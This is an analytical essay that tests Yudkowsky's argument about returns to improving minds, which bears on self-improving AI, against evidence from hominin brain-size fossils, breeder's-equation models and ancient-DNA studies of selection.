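For a self-improving AI, the ability that matters is skill at improving minds. A measure of this skill would have to apply to a single system, separately from the knowledge it inherits and the number of copies at work. Its scale would also have to relate ability to how much design work a mind completes in a given time.

The growth of ability depends heavily on that relation. Suppose that selection pressure was constant and that ability, *A*, rose in proportion to brain volume. Then each unit of selection, *S*, raised ability by a fixed percentage, so d*A*/d*S* = *cA*. Now suppose the mind does its own design work in place of selection. If it works at a rate of *aA*, then d*A*/d*t* = *acA*², and ability becomes infinite after a time of 1/(*acA*₀), where *A*₀ is its starting ability. (The equation would stop being true long before that.) If it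 works at a rate of *a* ln *A* instead, then ln *A* grows exponentially, so ability still rises very fast but is always finite. If cleverer minds do design work no faster than others, ability only grows exponentially, as it did under selection.

The fossils are the same in all three cases. Changing the scale makes no difference as long as we also convert the rate of design work to the new scale, but we first have to know that rate on some scale. Researchers can time a machine on design tasks, but they can't time *Homo erectus*, and neither its skull volume nor the number of steps needed to make its handaxes can substitute for that measurement.

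Step 1 therefore can't be tested in the form the argument requires. Fossils can be used to test whether brain volume rose steadily. Anyone who draws a conclusion about cognition from that has to supply a rule relating the two and explain why it should be proportional rather than logarithmic.

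## How fast hominin brains grew

Brain volume is the only measure of hominin cognition with enough data to test whether progress was steady. Researchers agree that our ancestors' brains more than tripled in size over about three million years, but disagree about whether the growth was gradual, whether it sped up, and whether it happened within species or when new species appeared. They all work from a few hundred skulls, many of them the same ones, so much of the disagreement comes from how they group and compare the skulls.

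### Two growth phases and two pauses

Gingerich built his series of 233 fossils by taking the median volume and median date that earlier studies gave for each skull. He left out children and the robust australopiths, a side branch with massive teeth. The remaining fossils have 98 different dates. For each pair of dates, he divided the change in brain size by the time between them, which gave 4,747 rates of change.

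How these rates vary with the length of the interval shows what kind of change took place. If brains grow steadily, the rate is the same over a thousand years as over a million. If they only fluctuate around a fixed size (stasis), two samples differ by about as much after a million years as after a thousand, so the rate is inversely proportional to the interval. In a random walk, where each step is as likely to go down as up, the typical difference grows with the square root of the time, so the rate falls with the square root of the interval. On a graph of log rate against log interval, the slope is 0 for steady growth, −0.5 for a random walk, and −1 for stasis.

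The 98 dates gave a slope of −0.71, between a random walk and stasis. This is odd, because the lineage's brains nearly quadrupled in size on Gingerich's own trend line. The typical gap between neighbouring dates is only 10,000 years, while the error in dating a fossil from the middle of the series is around 100,000 years. Over such short gaps, differences between individual skulls and errors in their dates easily hide a slow trend.

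Gingerich therefore grouped the fossils into periods of 100,000 years, smoothed the averages slightly, and repeated the test on every run of at least five periods. He found that brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. The two growth phases cover 1.2 million of the 3.2 million years. If brains didn't grow at all outside these phases, they grew about 2.7 times as fast during them as the long-term average.

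The boundaries between the phases are blurred. Some runs that show significant growth begin 1.1 million years ago, while some that show significant stasis last until 0.4 million years ago. Some of the significant results may also be due to chance. Only 28 of the periods contain any fossils, and they form about 300 overlapping runs of five or more periods. At the usual 5 percent threshold, we would expect around 15 of these runs to look like growth or stasis even if brain size had only drifted at random. Gingerich's significant results form clear clusters, but overlapping runs would tend to cluster anyway because they share most of their fossils.

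Other researchers have found some of the same turning points. According to *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues estimated that the growth trend changed 2.10 million years ago, give or take 70,000 years. Diniz Filho and colleagues (2019) cite older work that found some stasis in relative brain size between 1.5 and 0.5 million years ago. So few skulls have been measured that these analyses can't be fully independent of Gingerich's. *Through Time and Across Traits*, published in August 2026, still uses his series and phases and adds no new skulls. It gives a slope of 0.415 for the long-term trend, compared with his 0.416.

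### Slow on average, fast over a few generations

*Evolving a Field* (January 2026) calls the intuition that human brains evolved unusually fast appealing and widespread, but argues that it needs testing against the rates that evolutionary theory predicts.

On Gingerich's trend line, brain volume rises by about 52 percent per million years, or about 0.015 cubic centimetres per generation for a brain of today's size. From his 4,747 rates, he also estimated that average brain size typically changes by 0.15 standard deviations, in either direction, from one generation to the next. For a modern brain, that is about 20 cubic centimetres, over a thousand times the long-term rate. The 0.15 figure is almost exactly the median of 814 rates that biologists have measured in the field for other traits and species.

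If all of those changes had been increases, the whole rise from *Australopithecus* to living people would have taken 87 generations, or about 2,200 years. That figure is unrealistic because some of the apparent change is noise in the data. When Gingerich grouped and smoothed the fossils, his estimate of the rate fell to 0.003 standard deviations per generation. Even at that rate, continuous growth would have produced the same increase in roughly 100,000 years.

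So brain size can probably change much faster than it did on average over the last three million years. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. It also means that the time hominins took to evolve large brains is a poor guide to how hard it was.

### Growth within species or between them

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues studied 285 skulls from the last seven million years, along with 431 estimates of body mass. They split each skull's age into two numbers: the average age of its species, and how much older or younger the skull was than that average. They used the first to test whether later species had larger brains than earlier ones, and the second to test whether brains got larger within a species over time.

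Püschel and colleagues ran the analysis a thousand times, each time with a different plausible family tree and with uncertain dates and species labels drawn at random. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members. After accounting for body mass and how closely the species were related, they found no additional trend from earlier species to later ones. They think each species' brains grew while it existed, and its descendants kept the gain.

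Body mass is the weakest part of the data. No estimate existed for 184 of the 285 individuals, so the team gave each one a value drawn at random from the known range for its species. The team found no link between brain and body size within species, but the random values would hide any real one. They point out that the link is also weak within living primate species, and they got the same results when they filled the gaps a different way.

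Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, had already reached a less absolute version of this conclusion. Their sample was 94 fossils, according to the Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *the progressive evolution of human brain size* (2018). They compared six models of change, including a random walk, stasis and sudden jumps, and found that gradual growth fitted best. They attribute most of the increase to growth within lineages and the rest to the appearance of larger-brained species of *Homo*. Growth within lineages accounted for 88 percent of the increase if they divided the fossils into fewer species, and 64 percent if they divided them into more.

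Tattersall and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same record. They think most increases in brain size coincided with the arrival of a new species, and see little sign of trends within species. In East Africa they find no consistent growth between about two million and 900,000 years ago. Two skulls from about 1.6 million years ago measure 848 and 804 cubic centimetres, while one from about 900,000 years ago, found at Olorgesailie in Kenya, measures only 700 to 800.

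How to interpret the increase in brain size among the Javan fossils depends on how they are classified. Brain volume averages 917 cubic centimetres in the older skulls from Sangiran, 986 in those from Sambungmacan, and 1,148 in the much younger ones from Ngandong. If all of them belong to *Homo erectus*, brains grew within a species. If the Ngandong people were a separate species, as Tattersall and colleagues think possible, much of that increase is a difference between species. Püschel and colleagues checked that merging some of the disputed species did not change their results. But Tattersall and colleagues suspect that the fossil record contains more species than anyone has recognized, and nobody can test for those.

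This dispute matters for Yudkowsky's argument because the input he considers is selection among the members of a population. If larger-brained species replaced smaller-brained ones, competition between species produced part of the trend. A larger-brained species must still have evolved its larger brain, but if it did so quickly in a small population, that growth may have left no fossils. The selection would then have been brief and intense, and we could infer very little about its strength from the dates of the fossils we have.

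### Did growth speed up?

In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) used data from living primates to predict each hominin's brain size from its body mass and the primate family tree, then measured how far the actual brain exceeded the prediction. For a primate with our body mass, they predicted 438 cubic centimetres. The average of 66 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls is 1,478 cubic centimetres, which is 238 percent larger. The excess was 59 percent for *Australopithecus afarensis*, 121 percent for *Homo erectus* and 201 percent for Neanderthals.

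They then fitted four models of how this excess changed after the split from chimpanzees. They scored each model with AICc, which falls as the fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower scores are better.

| Model | AICc |
|---|---|
| Random change | −14.58 |
| Steady increase | −17.56 |
| Accelerating change in no set direction | −21.93 |
| Accelerating increase | −23.38 |

By the usual conversion, the data favour an accelerating increase over a steady one by about 18 to 1, but over acceleration in no set direction by only about 2 to 1.

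This is decent evidence against a constant rate, but it rests on the averages of nine species, and none of the four models included pauses. If brains stayed nearly the same size for over a million years and then grew in two bursts, as Gingerich believes, a model with acceleration would fit better than a straight line even if the second burst was no faster than the first.

Püschel and colleagues also found that brain growth accelerated, this time within species. Brains grew slowly within *Australopithecus africanus* and faster within *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*. The correlation between a species' growth rate and how recently it lived was 0.74, or 0.9 without Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest. The team used the logarithm of brain size, so the later species' brains were growing faster in percentage terms, not just in absolute volume. Robert Barton co-wrote both papers, and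 both depend on reconstructed family trees.

It is harder to say whether Gingerich's second growth phase was faster than his first, because the answer depends on which hominins we count as our ancestors two million years ago. The species averages given by Tattersall and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In the second phase, brains grew from 959 cubic centimetres (*Homo erectus*) to 1,499 (late Ice Age *Homo sapiens*) in 700,000 years, or about 6.6 percent per 100,000 years. The rate for the first phase is practically the same, about 6.3 percent, if brains grew from 609 (*Homo habilis*) to 825 (*Homo ergaster*) in 500,000 years. But if the first phase started from the 446 of *Australopithecus afarensis*, the rate is 13 percent, about twice that of the second phase.

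Researchers also disagree about when hominin brains first became unusually large for their bodies. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, from July 2026, reports that the australopiths fit the normal relation between brain and body size for their group of primates, and that the steep rise begins with *Homo* about 2.5 million years ago. Miller and colleagues found that every hominin they studied, including the australopiths, had a brain at least 51 percent larger than expected for its body size. The two analyses use different baselines. The early difference in absolute volume between australopiths and chimpanzees was small. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers of southern African hominin diversity* gives a range of 307 to 461 cubic centimetres for living chimpanzees and 391 to 568 for adult *Australopithecus africanus*.

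### Have human brains shrunk?

Researchers also disagree about the most recent part of the record. DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that human brains have shrunk in recent times, and compared this with the evolution of ant brains. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski disputed the decrease in a reply.

In the averages given by Tattersall and colleagues, brain size has fallen by 169 cubic centimetres, or about 11 percent, since the late Ice Age. The Ice Age average comes from only 29 skulls, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Modern brains have a standard deviation of about 124 cubic centimetres, so the average of 29 randomly chosen people would typically be off by only about 23. But fossils are not a random sample, and the Ice Age average will be too high if, for example, the 29 skulls include more men than women.

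The modern average is uncertain too. Gingerich cites a nineteenth-century collection of 906 weighed brains that works out at an average of 1,244 cubic centimetres. Against that figure, the decrease would be 17 percent instead of 11. Part of the difference arises because a weighed brain doesn't include the fluid and membranes inside the skull. Choosing a different comparison group can therefore easily create or hide a small change over time.

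The June 2025 paper *Why did the human brain size evolve?* compares a mathematical model of brain evolution with the fossils. In the model, brains reach their largest size about 180,000 years ago and then lose only about 20 grams, whereas the fossil data point to a larger decrease within the last 10,000 years.

The dispute makes little difference to the long-term trend. Using today's average as the end point instead of the Ice Age average lowers the overall growth rate since *Australopithecus afarensis* by about a tenth.

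### Why no other species caught up

Yudkowsky's second argument against strongly diminishing returns doesn't depend on fossil dates. He argues that if each improvement in cognition took far more selection than the last, the leading species should slow down and others should almost catch up. For example, hominins would have taken so long to go from protolanguage (words without real grammar) to complex syntax that chimpanzees would have had time to evolve protolanguage themselves. By comparison, he writes, millions of species are poisonous, and none has far better poison than all its rivals.

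In the invented example from earlier, four steps of improvement take 11,110 units of selection if returns diminish strongly. A species with a tenth as much selection could still complete three steps, which take 1,110. With linear returns, four steps take 40 units, and a species with a tenth of that could not complete even one. A large lead is therefore harder to explain if returns diminish strongly. But with mildly diminishing returns, four steps take 52 units and the second species again completes none, so the lack of rivals is not evidence against that curve.

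The argument also assumes that the other species was under a fair amount of selection for better cognition, and chimpanzees may not have been. Their brains now average 405 cubic centimetres. The only measured skull of *Sahelanthropus*, possibly the oldest known hominin, held 360 to 370, and Tattersall and colleagues presume that other apes of the time were similar. If so, chimpanzee brains have grown by only about a tenth in seven million years. Yudkowsky himself takes seriously the idea that hominin brains were under a thousand times as much selection. In the strongly diminishing example, a species with a thousandth of the selection completes one step out of four, which could easily be true of chimpanzees.

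Other hominins are a better test. Tattersall and colleagues find that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. The table uses their averages.

| Lineage | Earlier average (cm³) | Later average (cm³) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo erectus* in Java | 917 (1.3 to 1.0 million years ago) | 1,148 (about 110,000 years ago) | 25% |
| Neanderthals and their likely ancestors in Europe | 1,233 (about 450,000 years ago) | 1,415 (Neanderthals) | 15% |
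| *Homo heidelbergensis* to *Homo sapiens* | 1,227 (600,000 to 200,000 years ago) | 1,499 (late Ice Age) | 22% |

The last row is the least certain, because Tattersall and colleagues treat *Homo heidelbergensis* as our ancestor only for want of a better candidate.

By brain size, then, our species did have a close rival until about 40,000 years ago. Neanderthal brains were on average only 6 percent smaller than those of Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky expects a near-tie like this if returns diminish. But the near-tie doesn't show that returns diminished, because the two species probably inherited large brains from a common ancestor. Two lineages that start with brains of similar size and face similar pressures will stay roughly level whether returns diminish, hold steady or increase.

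*Homo erectus* in Java had been separate for longer. Its brain grew by about 24 percent per million years, less than half the rate of Gingerich's trend line. By about 110,000 years ago, its brain was still a fifth smaller than that of an early *Homo sapiens* from Herto in Ethiopia. It was falling behind in brain size, but by much less than chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky could answer that similar brains don't imply similar minds. Tattersall and colleagues believe that only *Homo sapiens* came to think in symbols, which would make the gap between minds much wider than the gap in brain volume. But then we can't measure the gap between minds from fossils, and the argument needs that measurement.

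All these rivals are now extinct, and competition may be the reason. Under the ecological principle of "competitive exclusion", two species can't live indefinitely on the same limited resources, because the better competitor eventually displaces the other. Tattersall and colleagues credit our ability to plan with eliminating every other hominin, though they assert this more than they demonstrate it. If they are right, the lack of rivals today doesn't show how large the advantage of *Homo sapiens* was, since a modest one would have had the same result given enough time. The poison comparison doesn't account for competition. Most poisonous species don't compete with one another, so a frog with a stronger poison does nothing to drive out a poisonous fish.

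Hominin species did not automatically exclude one another, either. Fossils found since 1950 have shown that several usually existed at the same time, contrary to the biologist Ernst Mayr's argument that year that the human way of life was too broad for more than one. Whatever kept them from displacing one another for millions of years seems to have stopped working after *Homo sapiens* appeared. Anyone applying Yudkowsky's test 50,000 years ago would have found at least one other species with a brain about as large as ours. The lack of living rivals is therefore only slight evidence against strongly diminishing returns.

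### Steady, accelerating or stepwise

Gingerich also tested how much his four phases depended on the length of the periods he used, by rerunning the analysis on the same skulls with other groupings.

| Grouping | Pattern from oldest to most recent |
|---|---|
| None | mostly stasis |
| 50,000-year periods | stasis, random change, stasis, random change |
| 100,000-year periods | stasis, growth, stasis, growth |
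| 200,000-year periods | random change, growth, random change, growth |
| One line through all the fossils | growth throughout |

He prefers periods of 100,000 years because they match the precision of the dates. That is a good reason, but better dating would justify shorter periods, which might show a different pattern. Du and colleagues suspect that even the gradual trends within lineages consist of short bursts of selection separated by stasis or random drift, with each episode too brief to detect in the known fossils.

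The line through three million years of fossils therefore supports calling brain growth steady, while the 100,000-year periods support calling it stepwise. The case for acceleration comes from comparing early species with late ones. Yudkowsky's impression that brain size rose linearly or slightly faster is fair over three million years. None of these researchers found that growth slowed over the period as a whole, and a tenfold slowdown should have been obvious even with crude dates.

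Hominin brain growth was not steady at the scale of 100,000 years. Gingerich's second pause lasted about 800,000 years, longer than the growth phase that followed it. If selection for better cognition continued at full strength during the pause, a great deal of selection produced very little brain growth. But selection may also have weakened, in which case the pause is not evidence about the returns to selection.

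## Was selection for intelligence constant?

Hominin brain growth shows no sign of slowing over the long run. In step 2 of his argument, Yudkowsky claims that selection pressure on cognition did not rise steeply enough to sustain this pace despite falling returns. Nobody has measured that pressure in an extinct hominin, so support for step 2 has to come from theory, models of why brains grew, and DNA from much more recent people.

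### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the average of the parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average of their whole generation. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. The response, *R*, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If brains average 1,330 cubic centimetres in the whole generation and 1,340 among the parents, counted this way, then *S* is 10. With a heritability of 0.5, *R* is 5, so the next generation averages 1,335.

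*R* divided by *S* is the return on one generation of selection. In breeding experiments, researchers add up *S* over many generations, plot the total change in the trait against that sum, and read the return from the slope. A similar plot for hominin cognition would settle most of the questions Yudkowsky's argument depends on, but we have only rough figures for the total change in brain size and no record of *S*.

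### What could have stayed constant

"Constant selection" could mean that the process of selection stayed the same, or its total strength, or the share of it that acted on cognition. The process (mutation, the shuffling of genes through sex, and unequal reproduction) was probably much the same for *Australopithecus* as for us, but the strength of selection could still have differed.

The total strength of selection depends on how unequally individuals reproduce. If every adult raised two children, no trait could be under selection. How much of the selection acted on intelligence depends on whether more intelligent adults tended to raise more children.

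If we measure *S* in standard deviations of the trait, then *S* = *r* × *V*, where *V*, the total, is the standard deviation of relative fitness and *r*, the share, is the correlation between the trait and fitness. Since *r* can't exceed 1, *V* sets an upper limit on the pressure on any one trait. Yudkowsky accepts that the total has mathematical limits, but points out that selection can shift from one trait to another, raising *r* for the second trait while *V* stays the same. He considers it possible that the pressure on brains has risen a thousandfold since *Homo erectus*, which would mean *r* was at most 0.001 beforehand.

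### How rising pressure can hide diminishing returns

Suppose that ability is a power of cumulative selection, *A* = *C*^*a*. Returns are increasing if *a* is above 1, linear if it equals 1, and diminishing if it is below 1. Suppose also that selection pressure grows with time as *t*^*p*, so that *p* = 0 means constant pressure. Adding up the pressure from the start to time *t* gives a cumulative selection of *t*^(*p*+1)/(*p*+1). Raising this to the power *a*, and leaving out the constant, gives

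*A* ∝ *t*^(*a*(*p*+1))

Only the product *a*(*p*+1) affects the pace, so we can't work out *a* from a record of ability over time unless we already know *p*. The table assumes an observed exponent of 1.5. That exponent puts 35 percent of the growth in the first half of the period, close to the roughly 34 percent on Gingerich's trend line if ability rises in proportion to brain volume. For four histories of selection pressure, the table shows *a* and how much selection the fourth equal step in ability requires compared with the first.

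| Selection pressure | *p* | *a* | Fourth step compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1.5 | 0.44 times as much |
| Rises with the square root of time | 0.5 | 1 | the same |
| Rises in proportion to time | 1 | 0.75 | 2 times as much |
| Rises with the square of time | 2 | 0.5 | 7 times as much |

So the same curve can come from increasing, linear or diminishing returns. A modest rise in pressure is enough to turn one into another.

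None of these histories would hide the strongly diminishing returns that Yudkowsky mainly wants to rule out. In the earlier example of such returns, four steps took 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of selection. For the steps to take equally long, selection pressure would have to rise tenfold with each step, or a thousandfold from the first to the last. That is a very large increase, but Yudkowsky takes increases of that size seriously.

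Yudkowsky accepts the general point. He expects the curve of ability against cumulative selection to lie below the curve of ability against time. This matches the algebra, where *a* is smaller than *a*(*p*+1) whenever selection pressure rises.

Püschel and colleagues found that brain size increased faster within later species, and take this as evidence against a single weak, constant selection pressure throughout hominin history. They suggest that selection for larger brains differed in strength between species, and that brains may have been in a feedback loop with social life, technology, culture or language. They could be right, but we can't tell from the skulls whether selection changed. Brain size could also have increased faster because heritability was higher, or because improvements became easier to find, as Yudkowsky suggested in *Hard Takeoff*.

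### Did difficulty set the pace at all?

The algebra assumes that hominins got smarter as fast as selection could make them. The brain-size figures give some reason to doubt this.

Gingerich's long-term trend is about 0.00011 standard deviations per generation. If we assume a heritability of 0.5, the breeder's equation gives a selection differential of 0.00022 standard deviations. For a brain of today's size, that is 0.027 cubic centimetres, the volume of a cube three millimetres on a side. Brains would have grown at this rate if, in each generation, the smallest-brained person in every 19,000 had no children and brain size had no other effect on reproduction.

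Selection this weak would be almost impossible to detect in living people. If *V* is 1, the correlation between brain size and fitness is also 0.00022, and researchers would need data on about 80 million people to distinguish it from zero. So it is not absurd to suppose that the correlation was below 0.001 at some time in the past, as the thousandfold scenario requires.

Random drift alone probably didn't produce the trend. In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, drift over Gingerich's 127,600 generations would typically move the average by about 2.5 standard deviations, whereas the trend covers 13.3. But the 0.00022 figure is a net average. Selection may have been much stronger during the growth phases, or it may have favoured larger brains in some periods and smaller ones in others, so that most of its effects cancelled out.

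Brains could probably have evolved much faster than they did. Gingerich estimated a rate of 0.15 standard deviations per generation, but he extrapolated it from much longer intervals, and nobody has tracked brain volume in a population from one generation to the next. His estimate of 0.003, from grouped and smoothed fossil data, is more reliable and still 27 times the long-term rate.

If brains could have grown 27 times as fast, one possible reason they didn't is that they were already close to the best size for their circumstances. A larger brain uses more energy, so each way of life has an optimum brain size, at which individuals leave the most offspring. Selection favours larger brains when the average is below the optimum and smaller ones when it is above, which keeps the average near the optimum. Biologists call this stabilizing selection, and Gingerich interprets the long pauses in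 brain growth as a sign of it. If the optimum rises slowly, average brain size rises slowly with it.

Suppose the selection differential, *S*, is always two percent of the gap between the average brain size and the optimum. For *S* to be 0.00022, the average has to lag behind the optimum by 0.011 standard deviations, or about 1.4 cubic centimetres. If heritability were half as high, each unit of selection would produce half as much growth. The lag would then double to 2.7 cubic centimetres, making selection twice as strong, and brains would grow at the same rate as before.

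In this example, the pace of brain growth depends only on how fast the optimum moves. Improvement could have become steadily harder throughout hominin history, and the skulls would look the same as long as brains could still keep up with the optimum. Steady growth would then be evidence about whatever raised the optimum, but it would be almost no evidence about the return curve.

Yudkowsky's possible answer is that better brain algorithms made each extra bit of brain more useful, which would raise the optimal size. If so, the optimum rose only as fast as evolution found better algorithms, and the difficulty of finding them would set the pace after all. This requires algorithms to be the main thing that moved the optimum, rather than something like a change in diet or climate. Gingerich looked at records of past environments, other animals and hominin behaviour, and found no simple explanation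 for any of the turning points in brain growth.

The moving optimum is therefore a strong objection to inferring difficulty from the growth of brain *size*. Whether the objection also applies to cognition depends on what made larger brains worth having.

### Models of what drove brain growth

Researchers have proposed many reasons for the growth of hominin brains, including harder foraging, competition with other hominins, and culture. They often test these by checking whether brain size correlates with factors such as diet or group size across living species. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* argues that such a correlation doesn't show which came first. Large brains might have come first and let animals cope with living in large groups. The paper recommends building models that predict actual brain sizes and comparing the predictions with the fossils.

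*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) extended one such model, which González-Forero and Andy Gardner had used in 2018 to compare ecological and social causes. In the model, females divide their energy among the brain, the ovaries and the rest of the body. A brain uses a lot of energy, but it lets a female learn skills that bring in energy. She uses these skills to forage alone or with a partner, to outwit another individual, or to join a partner in outwitting another pair.

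In the model, the mix that best reproduced the brain and body of *Homo sapiens* was 60 percent solitary challenges, 30 percent cooperation and 10 percent competition between groups. Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills instead of using energy to grow larger brains of their own. Competition between individuals set off arms races in brain size, but the energy brains require prevented these from settling at human-sized brains and bodies. Human-sized brains also required that individuals keep benefiting from learning when they were already highly skilled. This might happen if a population has accumulated enough knowledge that skilled individuals always have more to learn, although the model doesn't represent culture explicitly.

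The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers chose them by searching for the mix that produced the right brain and body sizes, so the match in adult size can't also confirm them. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* reports no data on how hominins spent their time against which to test the percentages.

The 2024 version adds evolution over time. González-Forero found that the model's average adult brain evolves from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms with no direct selection for brain size. In the model, survival doesn't depend on the brain, and fertility depends only on how many mature ovarian follicles a female has. Brains get larger because the genes that enlarge them also lead to more follicles later in life.

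To describe this, we need a version of the breeder's equation for several traits. With two traits, it is

change in brain size = *G*₁₁ × *β*₁ + *G*₁₂ × *β*₂

Here *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the strengths of direct selection on brain size and on follicles, *G*₁₁ is the heritable variation in brain size, and *G*₁₂ measures how much the two traits vary together genetically. In González-Forero's model *β*₁ is zero, so all the growth comes from the second term, and brain size wouldn't evolve if *G*₁₂ were also zero.

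This finding depends partly on what counts as direct selection. In the model, a larger brain gives a female more skill, which gives her more energy, which she can turn into follicles. Brain size can therefore still affect how many offspring she has, which is what "selection pressure" means in Yudkowsky's argument. González-Forero distinguishes direct selection from "total" selection, and brain size can be under total selection without being under direct selection. An earlier study he discusses concluded the opposite, that selection for brain size itself must have driven the growth from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo sapiens*. It assumed that selection on other traits didn't matter and that genetic links between traits stayed constant.

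The more important result for Yudkowsky's argument is that brains stop growing when conditions stay the same. Selection for follicles continues, but eventually no heritable variation is left that would increase their number. To get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*, González-Forero had to change the conditions by giving the females more solitary challenges and fewer cooperative ones, and by letting them benefit from learning for longer. In this model, then, brain growth levels off under steady selection and resumes only when the way of life changes, which is very similar to brains following a moving optimum.

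However, the model does not reliably show how fast brain size evolved. In it, Neanderthals reach their full brain size about 1.1 million years after starting from a brain like that of *Homo habilis*, much sooner than the fossils indicate. Brain size in *Homo ergaster* swings between large and small before stabilizing. Nobody has calibrated the model's speed against data, so the 1.1 million years is only illustrative.

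### What DNA shows about changing selection

Geneticists can measure selection more directly by estimating from DNA how strongly it favoured a particular gene variant. In 2007, the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues argued from genetic evidence that human evolution had sped up, perhaps a hundredfold, since the beginning of farming. Yudkowsky was "shocked" by the claim but thought much of the change might involve skin colour and the digestion of milk and wheat. Even if the claim is right, selection pressure need not have risen a hundredfold. A larger population produces more mutations, so evolution can speed up without any single variant becoming more useful.

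Later evidence initially made recent selection look rare. According to Technology Networks' *Natural Selection Shaped Modern Human Genomes More Than Previously Thought*, earlier studies of ancient DNA had found only about 21 cases of directional selection, in which one variant steadily gains at the expense of another. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) looked at 7,244 people from five regions and found 31. They confirmed that classic sweeps, in which strong selection spreads a variant to the whole population, are rare in recent human evolution. But even in Europe, where they had the most data, their method would miss about half of the variants with a two percent advantage.

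A much larger study found far more selection. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years. Migration can also make a variant more common, so they tested whether the date when a person lived helped predict each variant's frequency after accounting for ancestry. They identified 479 places in the genome where selection almost certainly acted, and estimated that the true number is in the thousands. The typical advantage of a selected variant was 0.86 percent. Selection on variants linked to immunity and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming.

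These studies show that selection on many individual genes changed over time. One variant, which makes people who carry two copies very vulnerable to tuberculosis, rose in frequency from almost zero to about nine percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. Selection then acted against it, and it fell to about three percent. Colbran and colleagues found that selection for digesting milk in adulthood was strong in Europe until about 100 generations ago and then weakened. Fossil skulls could not show changes this fast, because the dating error for a typical skull is about 100,000 years.

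The evidence on cognition is harder to interpret. Thousands of genetic variants each affect it very slightly, so geneticists use a polygenic score, which adds up a person's variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with the trait in living people. Akbari and colleagues found that scores for several traits shifted by about one standard deviation over 10,000 years, falling for body fat and schizophrenia and rising for cognitive performance. This is about 0.0025 standard deviations per generation, more than twenty times Gingerich's long-term rate for brain size. However, a polygenic score captures only part of the variation in a trait, so the trait itself may have changed less.

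*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports that a score for general cognition rose over time, in 3,244 ancient people from western Eurasia. The two studies cover the same part of the world and overlapping periods, so this confirmation is only partly independent. The second study also calculated a score from language-related variants in parts of the genome that evolved unusually fast in our ancestors, and that score stayed flat over almost 19,000 years. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* tested 104 variants linked to dyslexia and found no overall sign of selection over 15,000 years, most of them before writing existed. If these results hold up, selection affected some mental abilities and not others.

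The rising scores don't prove that selection favoured intelligence. Researchers derived them from people in industrialized societies, where cognitive performance means things like test results, and Akbari and colleagues caution that nobody knows how the scores relate to what was useful in the past. The same variants may have spread because of other effects. Among the selected variants, Akbari and colleagues found that those linked to immunity and inflammation were several times more common than chance would predict, but they found no such excess for mental or behavioural traits. The cognitive scores could still have risen through tiny shifts in a great many variants, but the lack of an excess makes the rise harder to attribute to selection for cognition.

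Average scores can also change without selection if one population gradually replaces another. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* links the height difference between northern and southern Europeans to different amounts of Eurasian steppe ancestry rather than to selection. The scores can also reflect differences between populations in ways that produce false signs of selection. Colbran and colleagues avoided this by testing scores only outside the region where they were developed. When they tested European scores in Europe, they found apparent selection on body mass and bone density, but could not rule out that it came from this kind of error.

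All of this evidence comes from the last ten thousand years, about 0.3 percent of the period that Gingerich's fossils cover, when brains did not grow and may have shrunk. According to The Debrief's *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*, David Reich, who led the work by Akbari and colleagues, calls the time between one and two million years ago the most important in human evolution, but accepts that ancient DNA can't reach it. DNA shows that selection on human genes can change quickly, but it can't show whether selection on cognition was stronger for *Homo erectus* than for *Australopithecus*.

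### Yudkowsky's reply: more selection, larger gap

Yudkowsky doesn't think that a large rise in selection would imply diminishing returns. If our ancestors' brains were under vastly more selection than chimpanzees' brains, he argues, we should mainly suspect that the cognitive gap between humans and chimpanzees is huge. Far more selection would have produced far more intelligence, and the returns might be simply linear. So anyone who expects geneticists to find enormous selection pressures in our past should also find it plausible that humans are vastly smarter than chimpanzees.

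He adds that three things can't all be true: a small cognitive gap, a large amount of selection, and steeply falling benefits from each new mutation. He says hominins would hardly have evolved if the benefits had been that small. But these benefits are measured in extra offspring, and sexual selection can keep them high even when a mutation improves cognition only slightly.

The human brain looks much like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, with a bigger prefrontal cortex but few new parts. This seems to count against intense selection, which might have been expected to build something more novel over millions of years. Yudkowsky responds that the parts of a complex design have to spread in order, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from chimpanzees. Stronger selection makes each variant spread faster, but it can't change the order. This explanation is reasonable, but it somewhat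 weakens his argument. If a thousandfold increase in selection didn't make complex new designs appear anything like a thousand times faster, then each unit of selection produced fewer of them than before.

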